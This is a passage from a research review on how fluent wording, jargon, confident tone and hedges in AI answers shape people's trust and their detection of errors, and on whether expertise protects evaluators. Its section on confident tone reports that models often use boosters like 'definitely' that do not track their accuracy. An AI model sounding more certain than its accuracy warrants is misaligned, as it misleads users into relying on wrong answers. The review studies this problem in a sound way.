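Larger studies have not always found an easiness effect. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) varied the amount of jargon in a text read by 1,192 people and could not reproduce the harmful effects. Less jargon made the author seem more honest and well-meaning, but did not make readers overrate their ability to judge. *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered study of 1,467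 lay readers, found that easiness had no effect on how trustworthy the summaries seemed. However, a University of Cologne team found the effect again in short animated videos, according to the German science news service idw.

These studies measured different things, and trusting an author is not the same as agreeing with a claim. The gap between the easy and difficult texts may also have varied across studies. In the pilot test of the climate texts, readers' ratings of the two versions differed by 1.6 to 2.7 standard deviations, a very large gap. Two ordinary AI answers to the same question would rarely differ that much, so the easiness effect is probably smaller in everyday use than the early experiments suggest.

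### When difficult wording impresses

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that most of the undergraduates he asked admitted to using complicated words to seem more intelligent. In his experiments, however, readers judged authors less intelligent when the wording was needlessly complex, because the text was harder to read. This held whether the original essay was good or bad.

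Difficulty can also raise a reader's opinion of a text. In *The virtues of opaque prose*, Galak and Nelson made the same text harder to read by changing the font or by using feedback from readers' facial muscles. Across three studies, readers rated hard-to-read text higher in quality when they thought its source aimed to inform than when they thought it aimed to entertain. The words did not change, so vocabulary cannot explain the effect, and readers apparently expected informative writing to take effort.

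*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Jargon made explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand. Readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in an otherwise incomplete explanation. People who first tried to produce their own explanation were less prone to overrate poor explanations that contained jargon.

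This fits the finding of Weisberg and colleagues that mentioning the brain makes a circular psychological explanation more appealing. It may also help explain why nonsense mathematics can impress people who are not mathematicians. In each case, a reader who cannot follow the difficult part gives the writer credit for it.

The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if people interpret ease differently in different situations. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue in a review that the influence of ease depends on what people expect, what they believe about effort and what they want to know. Difficult wording seems to put readers off when it is plainly unnecessary, as in Oppenheimer's essays, but to impress them when they expect the subject to be hard and assume the difficult words are needed. What people are asked also matters, because someone can find an explanation satisfying and still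 be unwilling to rely on their own judgment of it.

A text can have the advantages of both easy wording and a scientific style. Jonas and colleagues varied scientific style separately from easiness and found that a more scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy. An AI answer with short sentences, a tidy structure and a few technical terms may be easy to follow and still technical enough to seem authoritative. A study that only compares plain wording with jargon would not test that combination.

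### Visual puzzles and logic problems

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the best-known claim that fluent AI explanations persuade people without helping them. They ran three experiments with university students in scientific and technical subjects. Two used visual puzzles from the RAVEN collection, in which the solver chooses from eight options the missing panel that completes the pattern in a three-by-three grid of figures. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers did not establish which students were skilled at either kind of problem, so they could not compare experts with novices.

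In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They could revise their answer each time. The explanations made students more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

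But those averages combine two kinds of explanation. In one block of puzzles, the students read a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the other they saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced a different model. Heatmaps contain no prose, so fluent writing can't explain their effect. The rise in confidence may have come from the text, the heatmap or simply from seeing any additional information.

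The second experiment divided 100 students into five equal groups and gave them ten puzzles each. Students without AI got 24.6 per cent right, and those who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5 per cent. The other three groups saw the answer with a text explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities for all eight options. The third experiment divided 80 students into four groups and gave each student ten LSAT questions, with answers and explanations from GPT-5. One group instead read explanations based on a commercial preparation guide. In both experiments, the AI was right on six of the ten problems for every group that had its help. In the table below, recovery means rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right one.

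| | Agreement with correct AI answers | Recovery from wrong AI answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

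In the puzzles, students with AI explanations recovered least from the AI's errors. The first version of the paper presented this as evidence that fluent explanations hide mistakes, but the revised version notes that the differences in recovery were not statistically significant. Each percentage is also based on only 80 judgments, from 20 students who each judged four wrong answers. The groups did not all see the same puzzles, because the researchers chose a separate set for each kind of support to get six right answers and four wrong ones from the model. Harder puzzles could therefore partly explain the lower recovery.

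Recovery is also a stricter test than avoiding overreliance. A student who rejected the AI's wrong panel still had to find the right one among the other seven, and students without help solved only about a quarter of the puzzles. Some who failed to recover may therefore have rejected the AI's answer and chosen a different wrong one.

The LSAT result is stronger. Students who saw AI explanations agreed with the AI's right answers and recovered from its wrong ones more often than any other group. They were also more accurate than the AI, scoring 72.5 per cent to its 60 per cent. If the explanations had only made students more willing to agree with the AI, they should have recovered from its wrong answers less often.

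Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit verbal problems better than visual ones. To check a statement about a visual problem, such as "the number of dark triangles rises by one in each row", a reader must find the triangles, count them and then compare eight panels, some of which may satisfy the rule for number but break another for size or shade. With a logic question, the reader can check whether a sentence in the explanation follows from one in the passage, and faulty reasoning can reveal a wrong answer.

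The content of the explanations may have mattered as much. For the LSAT, GPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about each of the four options, so students could read something about the right one even when GPT-5 chose wrongly. For the puzzles, Claude explained only the option it had chosen. The models also differed, and Claude had trouble counting shapes, so the researchers sometimes gave it the numbers. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes. An obvious next step would be to give LSAT students an explanation of only the chosen option. If recovery fell to the level of the group that saw only the AI's answer, the explanations of the other options would probably account for more of the benefit than the verbal format does.

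Students' ratings of clarity are the closest thing in these experiments to a measure of fluency. On a five-point scale, they gave the AI's explanations 3.50 for the puzzles and 4.40 for the logic questions. Recovery was better on the logic questions, where students found the explanations clearer, which doesn't fit the idea that fluent prose hid the errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks and models differed.

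### Energy forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that had scored well for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. A statistical model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short explanations of its forecasts. The same two language models then served as the readers, standing in for people without technical training. No human took part in the experiments, so the results are about how language models respond to explanations.

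In the first of five tasks, the readers estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the underlying data alone and 39.2 per cent when they also had an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the first four tasks, though the results were too imprecise to rule out a modest gain.

A second task included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week's forecast. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. The rise was small, however, and the evidence for the placebo's effect was borderline (p = .051). In the first task, adding the explanation to the full data did not significantly raise confidence.

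The fifth task gave the clearest result. The researchers corrupted some of the data to make forecasts unreliable, and asked the readers which forecasts they could rely on. The table restates the results as acceptance.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable forecasts accepted | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Unreliable forecasts accepted | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Discernment | 25 points | 13 points |
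| Sensitivity d' | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Criterion c | −1.08 | −1.58 |

Discernment fell by almost half, but sensitivity hardly changed. The explanations seem to have made readers more willing to accept forecasts in general. Readers already accepted nearly all the reliable forecasts, so most of the additional ones they accepted were unreliable. The explanations also described the corrupted data as if it made sense. An explanation that pointed out the strange figures might have had the opposite effect, however smoothly it read.

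### Separating fluency from the explanation

Most AI studies compare a fluent explanation with no explanation, or with a different kind of help such as a heatmap or a set of probabilities. Any effect could therefore come from the reasons in the text, its length, its confident tone or its mere presence, rather than its fluency. The placebo explanation rules out some of these possibilities, but it changes the content and keeps the fluency the same. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to compare versions that are easier and harder to read but give the same reasons at the same length and level of certainty, for both right and wrong answers.

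Changing the color of the text, as Reber and Schwarz did, makes it harder to read without altering the content, but people seldom read AI answers in hard-to-read colors. Replacing familiar words with technical ones is closer to real use, but readers may take the technical words as a sign of knowledge. An experiment could test the two changes separately and together. If both made readers less likely to accept an answer, difficulty would be the likely reason. If hard-to-read colors lowered acceptance but technical words raised it, readers would probably be taking the vocabulary as a sign of knowledge.

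Each participant would also have to rate how easy the text was to read, because a text that is hard for novices can be easy for domain experts. A cardiologist may read "myocardial infarction" as easily as her patient reads "heart attack". If the two groups responded differently to the same explanation, it might be because only the novices found it hard to read.

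## Confident tone

Boosters are words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly", "definitely" and "without doubt", and hedges are words that weaken one, such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems". A writer can also boost or hedge in the first person, with phrases such as "I am certain" or "I'm not sure, but". An AI system that wrongly answers the question about two carts that collide and stick together can boost its answer ("it is clearly linear momentum"), hedge it ("it might be linear momentum") or do neither ("it is linear momentum").

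Tone conveys confidence less precisely than a stated probability. Readers can test "I am 90 per cent sure" by collecting enough such answers and checking whether about nine in ten are right, but "I'm pretty sure" has no agreed value. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three annotators in each of five languages to rate how certain a model's phrases sounded. The annotators' agreement was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

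Tone also differs from the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. A model may give linear momentum a probability of 40 per cent, more than any other option, and still write "clearly" in an explanation that doesn't show the reader that probability.

### The confidence heuristic

People tend to take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works as long as more confident speakers are more likely to be right. For example, someone who knows a town well usually gives directions with less hesitation than someone who is guessing, so a stranger is more likely to get good directions from the more confident person.

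MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid cue to accuracy when they know nothing else about a speaker, but that once people learn how well the speaker's confidence has matched the facts, they rely on that instead.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested how a witness's confidence affects credibility among college students in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*. The British Psychological Society describes one experiment in which two witnesses testified about a car accident. The students at first found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, though only the confident one had been sure about it. After that, the students found the unconfident witness more credible.

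In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and children aged five and six used a speaker's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility. Only the adults judged speakers less credible when their confidence did not match their accuracy, so making this adjustment seems to take some maturity.

The correction depends on somebody exposing the error. The experimenters told the students about the witnesses' mistake, but a person who asks an AI system about a drug or a tax rule may never find out that the answer was wrong, or may find out months later and blame something else. Novices are in the worst position, because if they cannot recognise a system's mistakes, it will seem to them to have been confident and right every time.

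Whether the presumption does harm depends on how closely the tone of AI answers matches their accuracy. Rathi and colleagues prompted three models from 2024 to include a marker of certainty or uncertainty in their answers to 7,494 multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects. The table shows how often the models' English answers were wrong, both overall and when they used strong wording such as "it is definitely".

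| | All answers wrong | Strongly worded answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6% | 38.0% |

Strong wording was a modest sign of accuracy in GPT-4o and almost useless as one in the two Llama models. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o included a confidence marker in only 29 per cent of its English answers, and those answers may not have been typical. But a reader who took "definitely" to mean what it would from a human adviser would have trusted all three models too much.

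### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) provided early evidence in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that an assertive tone makes factual errors harder to notice. They collected 1,500 outputs from five language models, which had summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. To vary the tone and wording, they put a hidden instruction before some requests and left the rest unchanged. One instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic well. A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms.

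Crowd workers, all native English speakers, marked the errors in each output and were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and two co-authors then marked 300 outputs themselves. They call these annotations "expert", but the study does not show that they had special knowledge of the subjects, and they concede that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The study therefore compares ordinary checking with more careful checking and provides no evidence about domain experts.

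The table shows the percentage of outputs that each group marked as containing a factual error or misrepresenting something in the request, such as the news article to be summarised. It excludes outputs in which the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: authors | Misrepresentation: crowd | Misrepresentation: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
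| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The authors found factual errors in about twice as many assertive outputs as cautious ones, but the crowd workers marked errors in less than a third as many assertive outputs as cautious ones. The workers marked errors at 57 per cent of the authors' rate for cautious outputs and 9 per cent for assertive ones.

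However, the hidden instruction to be cautious also tended to make outputs shorter, leaving fewer claims that could be wrong. Misrepresentation allows a fairer comparison, because the authors found it about as often in cautious outputs as in those without an instruction. The crowd workers still marked it in 8.5 per cent of cautious outputs, against 5.0 per cent of those without an instruction.

Some of those extra marks may have been false alarms. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers outputs that answered a different request from the one displayed. The workers marked these outputs as factually wrong more often, even though the mismatch did not make their facts any less true. A poor overall impression seems to have affected how the workers judged specific errors, and a hesitant tone could create a similar impression.

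The paper's own figures also come from few outputs. If the 300 outputs were spread evenly over the five versions, each version had about 60, and the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent is roughly six outputs against fourteen.

Complex language had a weaker effect. Crowd workers marked factual errors about as often in simply worded outputs as in complex ones. Their rate was 20 per cent of the authors' rate for simple language and 24 per cent for complex language, so long words and technical terms did not hide factual errors as an assertive tone did. Complexity and assertiveness were not fully separate, since people also rated simply worded outputs as less assertive.

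### Planted errors in three tones

Park and colleagues isolated tone better, by changing individual words. Each of their 800 participants judged one moral verdict and the reasoning behind it, but the study did not measure participants' expertise. The researchers started with sound reasoning written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and added one of three kinds of error to some of it. An omission removed a step the verdict depended on, a contradiction reversed a claim made elsewhere in the reasoning, and a hallucination added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text.

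Each piece of reasoning then received one of three tones at random: hedged (e.g. "might", "appears"), neutral (e.g. "likely", "suggests") or confident (e.g. "definitely", "it is evident that"). The tones differed in length by an average of 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words), so length cannot explain the results.

Participants reported an error in 39.4 per cent of the reasoning with an omission, 69.0 per cent with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent with a hallucination. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of sound reasoning. Subtracting these false alarms leaves about 24 points for omissions and more than 50 for each of the others. Omissions are harder to notice because they leave no statement to object to, unlike contradictions, which give the reader two statements to compare. Readers may also fill in the missing step themselves, assuming it was too obvious to mention. Park and colleagues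 found that omissions were also the most common of the three errors in the ordinary output of six models, which makes the low detection rate worrying.

| | Hedged | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error | 50.4% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.78 |
| Trust in the system (1–7) | 2.56 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

A confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39 per cent compared with a neutral tone, in a statistical model that accounted for the scenario and the type of error (coefficient −0.49). The raw percentages in the table give a smaller reduction, of about 23 per cent. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

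Participants in this experiment reported fewer errors in confident reasoning, but they did not trust the system more or agree with it more. This does not fit the common claim that a confident tone makes people trust AI systems more and therefore accept what they write. A survey of trust alone would have found no effect of confident wording.

One likely reason is that participants already had opinions about the moral scenarios. When the reasoning was sound, average agreement was 5.86 if the verdict matched the official label and 2.54 if it was the opposite. People who can judge an action themselves have little need to rely on the system's tone. Participants also seem to have judged the reasoning by the verdict, since they reported errors in 4 per cent of sound reasoning when the verdict matched the label and 27 per cent when it did not. A patient reading about a drug dose usually has no such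 opinion, so tone might well affect agreement there.

The experiment was also too small to detect an indirect effect of confident tone on trust through missed errors. Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error rated their trust in the system 3.12 on average, and those who reported it rated their trust 1.99. Confident tone lowered error reports by 6.5 percentage points. Even if missing the error caused all of the difference in trust, that drop would raise average trust by only about 0.07, while the margin of error around each average in the table was nearly 0.2.

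It is less clear whether a confident tone made participants worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. The percentages for the three tones average 46, but participants reported errors in about 58 per cent of the flawed reasoning, so the figures for tone appear to include the sound reasoning as well. Some of the drop in reported errors may therefore be fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. Park and colleagues note that the effect was largest for omissions, which could mean that boosters are especially good at hiding a missing step, since "obviously" implies that the step needs no explanation. But a general reluctance to report errors would also have its largest effect, in percentage points, on omissions, because participants reported them nearly half the time.

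### Reliance on wording alone

Tone should matter most to people who have no other way to judge an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an AI system's answers to trivia questions when it expressed different levels of confidence. Nobody relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". The rate was 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 per cent for "I am sure it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's".

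Phrases with nearly the same meaning sometimes had quite different effects. "I'm pretty certain it's" reached 80 per cent, 28 points more than "I'm pretty sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase was probably judged only about 25 times, and small differences between phrases mean little. But the difference between doubtful and certain wording is far too large to be due to chance.

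Rathi and colleagues tested whether this holds across languages. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people with advanced skills in both that language and English. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in each of their two languages. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI response, such as "It is most likely", and the participant chose either to use the response or to look up the answer later. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences between the languages were unlikely to come from differences between the participants.

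The researchers then multiplied the rate of reliance on strong wording by the rate at which strongly worded answers were wrong. They call the result overreliance risk, an estimate of the percentage of strongly worded answers that would be both wrong and relied on. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
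| Strongly worded answers wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

Participants in this experiment saw phrases such as "it is definitely" without the answers that would follow, so none of them accepted a wrong answer. The error rates also come from exam-style questions in many subjects, while the reliance rates come from geography trivia. A geographer who saw the wrong capital after "it is definitely" would probably reject it. The reliance rates therefore measure how people respond to tone alone, and probably exaggerate its influence on someone who can read and assess the whole answer.

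Participants relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", even more than on strong wording, such as "I am certain". Perhaps strong wording makes readers consider whether the answer could be wrong, which they may not do when they read a plain statement. Removing boosters such as "definitely" from AI answers may therefore not make readers more careful.

Hedging is customary in Japanese, and 59 per cent of the confidence markers in GPT-4o's Japanese answers were weak. Yet participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they read the hedges as ordinary politeness. If a system hedged nearly everything in English, its users might come to read its hedges the same way.

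### Hedging and discernment

Hedging may improve discernment, or it may only make people reject more answers of every kind.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedging on 404 online workers. Each worker answered eight yes-or-no medical questions chosen so that most laypeople would not know the answers. The participants were therefore probably novices, though the researchers did not test their medical knowledge. They could use any resources, including the internet.

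One group worked without AI. The other three saw four right and four wrong responses, based on those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. For two of these groups, half the responses, chosen at random, began with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". The hedge was either first-person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the response stayed the same.

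| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges produced a statistically significant drop in agreement with the AI and a statistically significant rise in accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects in the same direction. Kim and colleagues drew on marketing research by Oba and Berger, in which personal hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones. The first person may strengthen whatever the speaker expresses, whether belief ("I feel like") or doubt ("I'm not sure").

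Half of the AI's answers were right and every question had two options, so discernment equals twice the participants' accuracy minus 100 points. That gives about 28 points without hedges and 46 with first-person hedges. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from statistical models. Still, agreement fell while accuracy rose, which could only happen if participants became much less willing to accept wrong answers in particular. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues also attributes the gain to reduced overreliance, though first-person hedges did not eliminate it.

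This result is surprising because the hedges were placed at random, so they gave no information about which answers were right. The participants must have got that information elsewhere. In the group with first-person hedges, 34.1 per cent reported searching the internet when the response was hedged, compared with 23.0 per cent when it was not. They also said less often that they had based their final answer on the AI's. A search is more likely to confirm a right answer than a wrong one, so even a randomly placed hedge can improve discernment if it makes people check.

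Among participants who saw some hedges, accuracy was 75.7 per cent for hedged responses and 73.6 per cent for the others, which is not a significant difference. Both figures are well above the 63.9 per cent of the group that saw no hedges. If each hedge had worked only on the response that contained it, accuracy should have been clearly higher for hedged responses, so seeing some hedges may have made participants warier of the system altogether.

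General wariness made sense in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time. People without AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, did better than people who saw the AI's responses without hedges. First-person hedges raised accuracy almost to the level of the group without AI. With a system that was nearly always right, the same wariness could make people less accurate.

When readers cannot check an answer, a hedge can help them tell right answers from wrong ones only if it tends to accompany the wrong ones. This is why participants in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues did better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. A rough calculation shows how much it can matter where the hedges fall. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, to people who judge by tone alone. At the rates Zhou and colleagues found, they accept 84 per cent of answers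 that begin "I am sure it's" and 4 per cent of those that begin "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The system hedges either none of its answers or 40 of them. Of the 40 hedges, 12 fall on wrong answers if they are placed at random and 24 if they are placed well.

| | No hedges | 40 hedges at random | 40 well-placed hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | 84% | 52% | 66% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 84% | 52% | 20% |
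| Discernment | 0 points | 0 points | 46 points |

Random hedges reduce overreliance from 84 to 52 per cent, but they reduce acceptance of right answers just as much, so they would look successful only in a study that tested wrong answers alone. Well-placed hedges do far better, but they still make these readers miss some right answers, because 16 of the 40 hedges fall on right answers. Readers who looked up the hedged answers, as some of Kim and colleagues' participants did, could recover many of the right ones.

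## Why expertise might protect an evaluator, and why it might not

When an AI system gives the wrong answer about the two carts, we can expect surface cues to sway a physics teacher less than a novice only if several assumptions hold, and any of them can fail.

Novices face an old philosophical problem, which Goldman (2001) traces in *Experts* to Plato's Socrates, who asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can give a listener good reason to believe its conclusion. In direct justification, the listener judges the premises and how well they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the listener infers from how someone argues that they probably know the subject, and so are probably right. Novices can seldom use direct justification because many of the premises are esoteric, meaning that people outside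 the field cannot tell whether they are true.

Goldman thinks the indirect way can be reasonable. A novice has some reason to favour a specialist who replies to every objection over a rival who replies to none. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce without knowing more than their rivals. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it.

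Novices can also consider whether other specialists agree, along with each specialist's credentials, stake in the outcome and track record. Little of this helps someone reading a single AI answer, with no rival specialist to raise objections and no record of how the system has done on similar questions. The reader can always see how smoothly the answer is written, but Goldman trusts that evidence least.

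An expert seems to escape this problem by judging the content directly. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Experts can check the content of an answer.
2. They do check it.
3. Their check catches the errors that occur.
4. What they find then replaces the surface cue in their judgment.

Experts need all four. If each held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41 per cent.

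### Answers that go beyond the speciality

Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who has a large fund of true beliefs about it and the skill to apply them to new questions. This definition doesn't imply expertise in neighboring domains, and a single AI answer can easily cover several. Suppose a cardiologist asks whether a heart patient can start an antidepressant and fly abroad the following week. She can check what the answer says about heart rhythm, but perhaps not the choice of antidepressant, and almost certainly not the airline's medical rules. She is a novice on those parts, and both she and the patient may fail to notice where her expertise stops.

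Checking part of an answer can help an expert judge the rest. If the cardiologist finds a mistake about heart rhythm that her patient would miss, she has a reason to doubt the rest of the answer. But this helps only if mistakes in different parts of an answer tend to occur together. If the cardiology is correct but an airline rule is invented, the answer would pass her check, and the correct part might even make her more confident about the rule.

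Goldman also allows for a weaker kind of expert, who knows the evidence and the leading opinions in a field but is largely wrong about its main questions. Such a person can check a correct answer thoroughly and still reject it because it conflicts with their mistaken views. Someone with a degree or job title in the field may be this kind of expert.

### Knowledge that goes unused

Experts are often busy, and a doctor who has to approve sixty AI-written letters in an afternoon may only skim them. But knowledge makes checking faster. The physics teacher needs one multiplication to reject the answer about the carts, while a novice would need a textbook. A moderate shortage of time could therefore widen the gap between experts and novices, and only a severe shortage would close it.

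But having time to look is not always enough. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students of biology and history to watch for errors while answering questions in both subjects. One question was, "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the errors were in bold and underlined. They presumably read the wrong word without comparing it with what they knew. They were currently training in the subject, so weak expertise doesn't easily explain these misses.

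Text that is easy to read may discourage readers from checking it against what they know. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repeating a false statement made people more likely to believe it, even when it contradicted what they knew. They compared two accounts of this effect. In one, people search their memory first and judge the statement by how easy it is to process only if they find nothing. In the other, they judge by ease first and search their memory only if the statement does not already feel true.

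The difference matters a great deal for experts. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that ease leads them to answer "true", and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The probability of accepting a false statement is then:

Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

For someone who knows the subject well, K might be 0.9 and G 0.5. If repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.3 and the person consults knowledge first, acceptance of the false statement rises from 6 to 6.5 per cent. If the person relies on ease first, it rises from 24 to 33.5 per cent, so expertise gives little protection.

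Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the ease-first account better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revised the knowledge-first account because recalling what refutes a false statement is harder than recalling what confirms a true one. After this revision, the two accounts fitted the older data about equally well. The results of two new experiments with 324 people fitted the knowledge-first account better. One experiment included very implausible statements, because the accounts differ most when people clearly know that a statement is false.

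The newer result is encouraging for experts, but it has two limitations. First, the statements concerned general knowledge, and a widely known fact may be easier to recall than one a specialist has not used since an exam. Second, repetition is only one source of ease, and participants in these experiments did not have to evaluate a long explanation.

Motivation might make experts more likely to use what they know. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of how members of the public judge AI output, suggests that professional data curators may be less inclined to accept AI explanations because they care more about the quality of their data, but it did not test any curators. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a thesis, a cue meant to motivate participants did not reduce the effect of repetition, even when they had the relevant knowledge. This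 is weak evidence about curators, though, because an experimenter's cue is a weaker motive than a professional reputation.

### Errors of omission

An expert can read every sentence of an answer, find nothing wrong and still miss that the answer leaves out the most important point. Park and colleagues found that people noticed omissions less often than contradictions or invented details, but they did not measure expertise.

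A much older experiment did include experts. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people respond to fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, the failure was a car that would not start, and the branches included a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". When the researchers removed some branches, the missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so people should have judged that branch much more likely. Experienced garage mechanics, like college students, hardly adjusted for what was missing. The mechanics' expertise came from practice, and starting trouble must have been among the problems they knew best.

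Later work found more benefit from expertise. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people with more knowledge of the domain also failed to adjust fully for missing branches, but they were more accurate and less biased than people with less. Those with less knowledge seemed to rely on how easily they could think of further causes, while those with more seemed to rely on the causes they recalled. This resembles the contrast between cue and content, although the study concerned ease of remembering, not ease of reading.

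It is less clear why people neglect what is missing. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. If missing causes do not come to mind, knowing more causes should help. If people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, knowledge may not help much, and an AI answer that looks thorough could be worse than one that looks sketchy.

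A good way for experts to catch omissions is to decide what an answer must contain before reading it. A doctor who always asks about kidney function before prescribing a certain drug will notice when an AI answer leaves this out. The mechanics may have done badly because they started from the diagram instead of their own list.

Experts can miss errors other than omissions. As AI systems improve, the errors that remain may increasingly be ones that experts would also make. The same knowledge could then let an expert catch nearly all of an older system's mistakes but few of a newer system's.

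### Habits learned from human writing

Experts spend years reading their colleagues' work, which may teach them that people who write fluently and in detail tend to know their subject. If so, experts would trust fluent, detailed AI answers out of a habit that novices have had no chance to form.

Scientific papers offer some evidence that complex wording was once a valid sign of quality but is misleading in AI-assisted papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. Among preprints from 2023 and early 2024 that showed no sign of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted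 preprints, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

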